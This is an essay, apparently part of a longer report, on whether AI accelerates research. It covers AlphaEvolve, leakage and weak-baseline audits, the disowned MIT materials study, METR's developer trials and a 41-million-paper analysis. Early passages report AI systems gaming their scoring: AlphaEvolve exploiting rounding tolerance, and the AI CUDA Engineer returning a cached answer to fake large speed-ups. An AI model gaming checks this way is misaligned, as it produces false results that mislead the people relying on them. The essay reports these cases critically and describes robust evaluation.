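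Google also says that AlphaEvolve cut the time engineers spend optimising a kernel from weeks to days. That could accelerate AI development more than the 1%, if engineers were waiting for the kernel. As with AlphaChip, Google published no comparison with a team of engineers working on the same kernel without AlphaEvolve.

Outsiders can test AlphaEvolve's mathematics more easily than its effects in a data centre. Tao and another academic mathematician worked with two Google DeepMind researchers to test AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Tao also reported that it exploited careless scoring. For example, when the scoring program allowed small rounding errors, AlphaEvolve could use them to get a high score for an invalid answer.

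In early 2026, Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal compared systems of this type with much simpler methods, such as asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best. The simple methods did as well or better on mathematical problems from Google's AlphaEvolve paper. This doesn't cast doubt on the improved solutions, which anyone can check. But the improvements probably came more from the language model and the way people set up the problems than from the evolutionary search.

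### The AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the maker of the AI Scientist, announced a similar system called the AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for machine learning.

Programmers outside the company tried the kernels almost immediately and found that one Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster was actually three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a way around the correctness test. The scoring program computed the right answer first and left it in the processor's memory, so the AI's kernel could return that answer without doing the calculation. Sakana apologised, withdrew the affected claims and revised its paper.

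A search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the fastest will tend to find any flaw in the scoring, even without deliberate fraud, because a program that skips the work runs faster than one that does it. A more thorough search therefore needs more reliable scoring.

A sound scoring system keeps the right answers, the timer and the test out of the program's reach, ideally in a separate process with cleared memory. The tests should use fresh inputs of many sizes, including awkward ones, and allow only as much rounding error as the task requires. The timer must stop only after the processor has finished, and the baseline should be the fastest existing kernel with its usual settings. After the search, someone should rerun the winners on tests that weren't used to choose them.

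A physical limit can expose the worst errors before anyone reads the code. To add two lists of a billion numbers, each four bytes long, a processor must read 8 gigabytes and write 4. If its memory can move 3,000 gigabytes a second, this takes at least

$$\frac{12}{3000} = 0.004 \text{ seconds}$$

A kernel that reports a tenth of that time has skipped some of the work.

### From checkable fields to the laboratory

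Marcus argues that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult in fields such as biology, so the methods behind the Riemann proof may not carry over. Williams also thinks the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Much of the difference comes from how long each check takes. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 answers and one is right. A computer that checks one answer per second will find it within 17 minutes, but testing them one at a time in a laboratory, at a week each, could take 19 years.

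In the laboratory, the AI would have to be far more selective about what it tests, and it would get much less feedback to learn from. Researchers can use a proxy metric instead of an experiment, but a search that can exploit a flaw in a timer can also exploit an error in a formula for how tightly a drug binds. Even the results of a real experiment may need interpretation, as the dispute over the A-Lab's crystals showed.

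Success in checkable fields carries over to the checkable parts of laboratory science. A chemist can immediately use a faster simulation or a correct data-analysis program, and AI development also includes a lot of checkable work.

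## How often machine-learning studies overstate their results

Well-known systems such as AlphaChip and the A-Lab attract unusual scrutiny, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary studies go wrong. Some researchers have instead checked many studies for the same few mistakes, mainly data leakage and weak baselines.

### Leakage in 30 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's papers. Across 17 fields, these researchers identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update.

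Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

- The model learns from the test data. Researchers may have no separate test set, prepare the training and test sets together, use both to choose the input variables, or leave duplicates of the same case in both.
- An input gives away the answer. One study used patients' blood-pressure drugs to predict whether they had high blood pressure.
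- The test doesn't match the claim. Researchers may test a forecasting model on data older than its training data, test a diagnostic model on patients it has already seen, or leave out the hard cases.

The total of 648 is a count of affected papers, not an error rate. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a lower bound because they didn't search every field systematically and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The share of papers affected ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to 156 of 171 in a review of legal studies. Most of the fields on the list are medical, but AI Snake Oil suggests this is probably because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully.

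### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked research on predicting civil war themselves. They narrowed 124 recent papers to 12 that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that gives each input a single weight. All four had leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight.

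An earlier version of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), traces the most influential mistake to a 2016 study by Muchlinski and colleagues. The study tested a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on a dataset with more than 95% of its values missing. The program used to fill the gaps had access to whether war had broken out in the test cases, so the filled-in values contained hints about the right answers. For example, the values for agricultural exports clustered in a narrow range for peaceful cases, and the random forest could learn to recognise that range. Logistic regression could not, because it gives exports a single weight, which can only make higher exports count for or against war.

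The usual score for such models, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a random case of war as riskier than a random case of peace, so guessing scores 0.5. When Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the missing data without using the test answers, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.64. Three logistic regression models had also benefited from the leak. Their AUCs fell from about 0.8 to between 0.54 and 0.68, so the best of them now beat the random forest.

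Two later papers repeated the error by reusing a dataset from the 2016 study in which missing values had been filled in. The fourth paper had a different problem, because some of its inputs recorded wars that were already under way. It reported 99% accuracy and compared this with always predicting peace, which is right 86% of the time. Predicting that this year will be like last year is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models did better.

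Kapoor and Narayanan's correction removes the evidence that complex models predict civil war better than simpler ones. It doesn't prove that complex models are useless for this, because, as they acknowledge, a dataset with 95% of its values missing is a bad test of any model. They also say that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. They found the errors because the researchers had shared their code and data, which many don't do.

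### How much leakage inflates a score

Some kinds of leakage barely change results. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) added different kinds of leakage to tests on 2,047 datasets and measured the change in AUC. Rescaling the training and test data together, a textbook example of leakage, changed AUC by no more than 0.005. Using test scores to pick the best of several models raised it by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best result from ten random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, raised it by 0.045. The increase from picking the best seed disappeared in datasets with 5,000 or more rows.

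Roth studied ordinary tables of data, but leakage can inflate results far more in medical imaging. If slices of one patient's brain scan end up in both the training and test sets, a model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% once the researchers kept each patient's slices in the same set. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found leakage in 74 of 119 evaluations from studies that detect schizophrenia from brain waves. Median accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without, but the two groups came mostly from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

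More recent work may be better. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. But the ratings were based on how the papers described their methods, which would not have revealed the civil-war errors.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Claims of acceleration depend even more on the baseline. To simulate how air or water flows, engineers divide space into a grid and solve equations for each cell at each time step. Many researchers have tried to speed this up with machine learning. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim searched the publications of 258 researchers and everything that cited two key articles. They found 82 papers, available by April 2023, that compared the speed or computing requirements of a machine-learning method with those of a standard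 one.

Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, a complaint critics also made about AlphaChip. They considered 14 comparisons fair and two doubtful. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

They propose two rules. One is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method also gets faster if it can be less accurate. On a two-dimensional grid, halving the number of cells along each side leaves a quarter as many cells, and the program can usually take time steps twice as long, so the work falls by a factor of 8. Going from 256 cells a side to 32 cuts the work by

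$$8^3 = 512$$

A researcher who compares a rough AI answer with a standard solution on the finest grid may report a huge speed-up that the standard method would also have achieved on a coarser grid.

The other rule is to compare with an efficient standard method, since some standard methods can be orders of magnitude faster than others. Machine-learning researchers often lack the expertise to choose an efficient one.

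McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. The most cited paper had claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times. In the repeated comparison, the AI was about 7 times faster at equal accuracy, though it ran on a graphics processor and the standard method on a laptop. Most of the ten came from highly cited papers about simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

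Even a fair speed-up leaves out the time needed to generate training data and train the model. Call this preparation time *C*. If the standard method takes time *t* per simulation and the AI is *s* times faster, the AI starts to save time after *N* simulations, where

$$C + N\frac{t}{s} = Nt \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{C}{t\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

Suppose preparing an AI model takes 100 hours and a standard simulation takes one minute. If the AI is 7 times faster than the standard simulation, it breaks even after 7,000 simulations. If it is 1,000 times faster, it still needs about 6,000 to break even, so neither speed-up would save time for someone who needs only a few hundred simulations.

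### Missing failures

Negative results are scarce in this field. McGreivy and Hakim examined 232 abstracts that described experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

They also compared their 76 papers with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard methods for this kind of problem. Authors mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract in 80% of the papers that claimed an advantage, but in only 8% of the papers on the slower networks. This strongly suggests selective reporting, although some authors may have left the comparison out because their readers already knew these networks were slower.

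Assessing the baselines also involved judgement. McGreivy and Hakim emailed every assessed paper's authors and received 15 replies, six of them expressing disagreement. They changed six of their 76 entries as a result.

A field can also fill up with false successes when nobody makes an obvious mistake. Suppose that researchers screen 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 1% truly work. The screen catches 90% of the ones that work and wrongly passes 5% of the rest:

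| | Candidates | Pass the screen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly work | 10 | 9 |
| Don't work | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58.5 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 candidates that pass the screen are real, or about 15%. The screen is fairly accurate, but there are so many bad candidates that the small share it wrongly passes outnumbers the real ones. If half of the candidates worked, about 95% of those that passed would be real. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) notes that large numbers of candidates and low prior odds are part of John Ioannidis's argument that most published research findings are false.

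If the researchers publish only the passes, readers see 58 or 59 successes and no failures. Publishing all 1,000 results would show that only 6% of the candidates passed, barely more than the 5% expected if none of them worked. If the successes were retested in a second, independent screen of the same quality, about 8 of the 9 real ones and 2 or 3 of the false ones would pass, so about 77% of those left would be real.

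### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Building a good baseline takes time, and AI can now do some of that work. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from recent papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 to write a program for each task that would run in 30 minutes or less without a graphics processor. They then measured how much of the published model's advantage over a trivial guess the program recovered:

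$$\frac{\text{baseline} - \text{trivial}}{\text{published} - \text{trivial}}$$

The comparison divides the baseline's improvement over guessing by the published model's improvement over guessing. If guessing scores 50%, the published model 90% and the baseline 88%, the result is 38/40, or 95%. The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the baseline matched or beat the published model in 12 of them.

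Some of these baselines weren't very simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural-network library. Claude often had access to the published score and may have been trained on some of the papers or data. On six tasks it recovered less than half of the advantage. Still, the papers appeared in leading journals, and a third of the published models did no better than a program that their authors could have tried in an afternoon.

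In chemistry, *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) tested 28 models that convert molecules into numbers used to predict their properties. All but one were worse than or practically equivalent to a standard "fingerprint", which records the small fragments a molecule contains. Further tests did not show that the exception was clearly better. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation sets of a well-known drug-screening benchmark.

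AI models sometimes do better than simpler methods. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025) compared AI crystal generators with ion substitution, which swaps elements in known crystals. Substitution produced unusually stable crystals, but only 1.4% of them were new when checked against a large database. The best AI models balanced novelty and stability better.

A materials model can also score well for the wrong reason. Some laboratories specialise in very efficient solar cells, so a model might do well by recognising which laboratory a material came from. Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, trained one model to guess a paper's authors, journal and year from the material's chemistry, and another to predict the material's properties from those guesses alone. This two-step method was right 90.0% of the time about whether a solar-cell material was among the most efficient 10%, compared with 89.9% for an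 ordinary model.

This result is weaker than it looks, because always answering "no" would also be right about 90% of the time. Jablonka's test on light-emitting molecules is more informative. The roundabout method predicted the colour of the light better than a simple average, but worse than an ordinary model. For battery capacity, it was no better than the average, so the shortcut doesn't exist in every case.

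Tests of language models have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Leakage of test material into training data varies widely. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) found that an average of only 4.8% of the material in Python coding benchmarks had leaked, though the figure was much higher for a few. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) identified leakage as a problem in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models in computer security.

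### Are other fields any better?

Kapoor and Narayanan's list draws on surveys that set out to find errors, so it can't give the error rate for machine learning in general or for the best work. This objection applies less to Ellington and colleagues, who chose their tasks without knowing how the baselines would do, although they could include only papers with public data. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) mentions a check of 100 highly cited papers that found inconsistent performance figures in about 30% of them. The best work has much stronger support, such as AlphaFold 2's results in a blind contest, and McGreivy and Hakim recommend such contests for other fields.

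Older fields have poor replication records too. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. A later project in cancer biology planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. The Scientist's *Study Finds Reproducibility Issues in High-Impact Cancer Papers* reports that the team often had to abandon a study because it couldn't get enough information about the methods.

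By this standard, machine learning doesn't look exceptionally bad, but the figures measure different things. When a psychology result fails to replicate, the effect may not exist. A machine-learning fluid simulation that was compared with a weak baseline usually works, and may well be faster than that baseline, but it may not save time for an engineer who already uses a better method.

Data leakage, weak baselines and unpublished failures nearly always make the AI look better than it is. Averaging the speed-ups from hundreds of papers therefore won't cancel out the errors, and a forecaster who relies on that average will probably overestimate how much AI accelerates research.

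## Trials that compare people working with and without AI

Most of the studies in these audits compared one program with another. Even a fair comparison doesn't show how much time a program saves a scientist or engineer. To measure that, researchers have to observe people at work, some with AI and some without.

### What randomisation adds

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of an AI tool from the effects of other changes made at the same time. For example, if a firm adopts an AI tool, buys new equipment and hires more scientists, and its patent filings rise from 100 one year to 125 the next, the comparison doesn't show how many of the 25 extra patents are due to the tool.

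Now suppose that the firm picks half of its teams by lottery to get the tool and makes the others wait a year. Teams with the tool file 25% more patents than the year before, and teams without it file 20% more. Equipment and hiring affected both halves, so the waiting teams show roughly what would have happened anyway. The tool's effect is then

$$\frac{1.25}{1.20} - 1 \approx 4\%$$

and not 25%. The lottery matters because managers would otherwise tend to give the tool to their keenest teams, which might have improved faster in any case. Chance can still put better teams in one half, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

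Firms may accept a lottery more readily if every team eventually gets the tool. Economists call this a staggered introduction, and the best-known study of AI in a research laboratory claimed to have used one.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a preprint titled *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed that an unnamed US firm had given 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool that proposes new materials. Teams supposedly received it in three waves, in random order. The preprint reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. The best researchers' output supposedly almost doubled, while the bottom third gained little.

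None of these figures is evidence, because MIT has disowned the study and the experiment probably never happened. A real experiment of this kind would have been better than almost anything else in the field, because it would have followed a large randomised group from ideas to products. The reported gains shrank at each step towards a product, as they would if later steps were bottlenecks, which may have made the results more believable.

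Leading economists welcomed Toner-Rodgers's paper. According to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, two prominent MIT economists were impressed: the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic" and David Autor was "floored". Dugan and Lahart's Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, reports that within weeks the paper reached a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, congressional testimony and *Nature*. Toner-Rodgers also submitted it to a top economics journal.

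Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, raised the first doubts that Dugan and Lahart describe, in a January 2025 email to Acemoglu and Autor. He thought the tool was too good for when the firm had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret.

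The BS Detector, a blog whose author trained in materials science, later listed more warning signs:

- A company that had run a randomised trial on a thousand of its own researchers would probably publish it, not hand the data to a first-year PhD student.
- The scientists worked on very different materials, from metal alloys to biomaterials, in proportions that fit no known company well.
- Almost every result was clear and statistically significant.
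- The preprint measured how much each new material's structure differed from known ones, which is hard even for specialists, and gave few details. The resulting graph looked much like one in a paper about drugs.
- It scored a material's quality by how close its properties came to a target, although companies often care more about durability, cost and ease of manufacture.

Some of these signs are weak on their own, because a real trial of a thousand people could well produce clear results. The complaints about structure and quality are more serious, but recognizing those problems requires knowledge of materials science, and most of the preprint's early readers were economists.

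Dugan and Lahart found stronger evidence, and write that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. Corning and 3M told them that neither company had run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. Corning had also filed a complaint in January 2025 over the web domain corningresearch.com, and the UN agency that decided the case said Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. An April 2024 draft divided the scientists into 421 teams, but a September draft had 221. Toner-Rodgers, however, told fellow students that the data came from a real company and only the agreement to use them was fake.

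On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy law kept MIT from publishing the findings of its internal review. MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn, and Acemoglu and Autor advised people not to rely on the paper's findings.

MIT began its review in February 2025, and the figures kept spreading while the review was confidential. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two publications that refer to the preprint, one from the Congressional Research Service in March and one from the European Central Bank in April. Neither body could have known about MIT's doubts. In January 2026 the economics catalogue IDEAS still displayed Toner-Rodgers's abstract, including the 44%, without a withdrawal notice. The two citing works it listed predate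 MIT's statement, so they don't show that economists still rely on the study. But someone who finds the preprint through the catalogue or one of the official reports may never learn that MIT rejected it.

Genuine experiments in materials science are much smaller. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) tested human and AI recipes for making known and unknown materials in one family of crystals. For the unknown materials, human recipes worked 17% of the time in the first round and 22% in the second, while AI recipes worked 22% and then 14% of the time. The uncertainties are 6 to 10 percentage points, too large to tell these rates apart. The experiment also compared human recipes against AI recipes, so it can't show how much faster a chemist would work with AI.

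### METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers

METR ran a much better-documented trial on programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. The developers listed real tasks from these projects, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then decided at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

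The developers had to define each task before the coin toss because AI can change how much people seem to produce. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain.

Becker and colleagues measured the change in working time:

$$\frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A value of −50% would mean AI halved the time. The researchers also asked the developers how much they thought AI had helped, and offered economists and machine-learning experts money for accurate forecasts of the result.

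| | Change in time with AI | Implied speed (1 = no change) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it narrowly excludes no effect. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

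Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which the models handled poorly. The models were also unreliable and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew better, though the trial was too small to be sure of such comparisons. The team thinks its results are consistent with large gains on small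 new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### The 2026 follow-up

The slowdown was measured with tools that programmers have long since replaced. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, and by February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. Those 10 took 18% less time with AI than without it (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

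METR considers its own estimates unreliable, mainly because the developers who expected the most from AI often refused to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has three such tasks and seven others that take 2 hours either way. All ten would take 74 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 73%. If the developer submits only the other seven, the trial finds no saving. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real bias is probably far smaller. The 73% would also be too high if, without AI, the developer would have dropped the three long tasks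 instead of spending 20 hours on each.

Time had also become harder to measure, because many developers now set an AI agent to work on a task and do something else until it finishes. They couldn't easily say how long the task had taken them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially. This is likely, because the missing tasks were mostly those on which AI would have helped most. But the measurements alone would not establish it, and they give very little indication of the size of the speed-up. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up isn't a clean measure of progress either, because six of the original 16 developers did not return.

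### Other trials of programmers and scientists

Earlier trials found that AI made programmers more productive. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished a small web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the task was very basic and probably resembled code in the AI's training data. Cui and colleagues later ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that access to AI raised output in these experiments by 26% on average, but senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The experiments measured output by counting completed tasks and pull requests. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to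 9% at Accenture. Some of that rise may come from developers splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The slowdown METR found can be consistent with these results, because METR timed experts working in their own code on tasks they had defined in advance. Averaging across such studies makes little sense. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures in the research on AI coding assistants and productivity, of which a single study typically uses about five.

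Randomised trials of working scientists are rarer, and the largest tested feedback on manuscripts. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected 31,020 recent preprints and, for a random half, emailed the authors AI-written comments. Over the following month, these authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the control group. Revisions were rare, so this amounts to one more for every 200 papers, or about 78 in total. The control group received no email, so part of the effect may have come from being reminded of the paper. The average also includes authors who never opened the comments, so the effect on those who read them could be larger.

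Wang and colleagues say that the feedback helped most where authors have less access to criticism, such as outside English-speaking countries. They base this mainly on the effect being statistically significant in those groups and not in the others, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between groups. The trial also doesn't show whether the revised papers were better or whether anyone finished a project sooner. Anthropic's trial with social scientists came closer to measuring that, and found more projects started but not more papers.

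### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with laboratory work, which requires manual skill as well as knowledge. The researchers' main concern was that a model that teaches laboratory skills might help someone make a dangerous virus. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks such as keeping human cells alive and copying DNA.

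Three of these tasks formed the core sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if ten people with AI had completed the sequence, twice as many as in the control group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group reached 21 of them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people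 had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis.

In the DNA copying task, participants with AI requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. An experienced biologist might have caught those errors, so the trial provides little evidence about how much AI helps professionals.

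A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recommends that such studies describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of using statistical tests. Detailed description helps explain a result, as it did with the wrong reagents. But Hong and colleagues needed the control group to show that most people would have failed with or without AI.

### How far people's impressions differ from measurements

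The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed, even though they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer (the correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't compare the two times. Some also found working with AI less tiring, and may have assumed they were working faster as a result.

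The biology trial found that using AI can lower people's opinion of it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. A novice whose cells have died knows that something went wrong, but a programmer may not notice that a task took two hours instead of 100 minutes.

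People often report much larger gains in surveys than researchers have measured in trials. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI. Their median answer was that it made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, according to Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling*. It also reports that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Anthropic's own engineers reported a 50% boost in late 2025, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that most developers in a 2025 industry survey felt more productive, but records of their work showed that code review was taking much longer.

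The developers in METR's trial believed they worked at 1.25 times their normal speed with AI when they actually worked at 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. That factor comes from 16 people using tools from early 2025, and nobody knows whether it applies to other people or newer tools. Dividing the survey's figure of 3 by 1.5 to get 2 may therefore not correct it accurately. Large effects should be easier to notice, so someone who finishes a 20-hour job in 2 hours is probably right that AI helped, even if the exact figures are off.

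### Why trials go out of date

A trial takes months to run, analyse and publish, and AI models improve in the meantime. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their last session. Wang and colleagues sent out their AI comments in the summer of 2024 and published in May 2026. Newer models would probably help the same people more on the same tasks, so an old trial's result is often closer to a lower limit on the benefit of current models than to an estimate of it. That isn't certain, because people also change how they work, and may give AI harder tasks or check its results less carefully.

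It is also becoming harder to keep the control group from using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on participants' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which describes an experiment on reproducing published papers, participants without AI had to add "-ai" to every Google search to suppress the automatic AI summaries.

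METR is considering several new designs. Enthusiasts might agree to give up AI if trials were shorter and paid more. If researchers chose the tasks, developers couldn't hold back those that suit AI, but the tasks might not resemble the developers' normal work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop them from picking tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger group to detect the same effect. Researchers could also compare a new model with last year's, which few people would refuse to use for a month. That would measure only the gain from the upgrade, so finding the total effect of AI would still require an estimate of how much last year's model helped.

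## Whether more papers and more code mean more progress

Trials follow a limited group of people for a few months. Databases of papers and code cover millions of people over many years and don't depend on volunteers, so they might show whether AI is already changing science as a whole. But they mostly count output, and more papers mean more progress only if the papers contain knowledge that other people can find and use.

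### A study of 41 million papers

The largest study of this kind is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

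The researchers found papers that used AI by training a language model called BERT on titles and abstracts, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. Experts labelled a sample from each field, and the model's F1 score against those labels was 0.875 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found. The model misses any use of AI that the title and abstract don't mention. The definition of AI is also broad. The most common methods include logistic regression and principal component analysis, which many scientists would call ordinary statistics. The results are therefore mostly about older machine learning, not chatbots.

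Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But AI users may have differed from other scientists to begin with. A well-funded laboratory with a lot of data is more likely to try machine learning, and would probably publish more than others even without it.

The way the team defined an AI user creates another problem. A scientist counted as one after publishing a single AI paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to do that. Imagine that AI has no effect on anyone's output and that 1% of papers happen to use it. Half of all scientists write 5 papers in their careers and the other half write 50. Their chances of having at least one AI paper are

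$$1 - 0.99^{5} \approx 5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

Most of the "AI users" are then prolific scientists. They average 45 papers, compared with about 22 for everyone else, so AI appears to double output even though it has had no effect.

Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users. They take this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Matching on early careers helps, but it can't account for later changes, such as a move to a richer laboratory.

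### Did science become narrower?

The same study found that AI papers cover less ground. A second language model turned each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The team repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field. For each set it found the centre, *c*, and measured the distance to the farthest paper:

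$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. The median was 4.63% lower for AI papers, and the gap appeared in all six fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that more people were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results. Topics with plenty of data attracted the most AI research.

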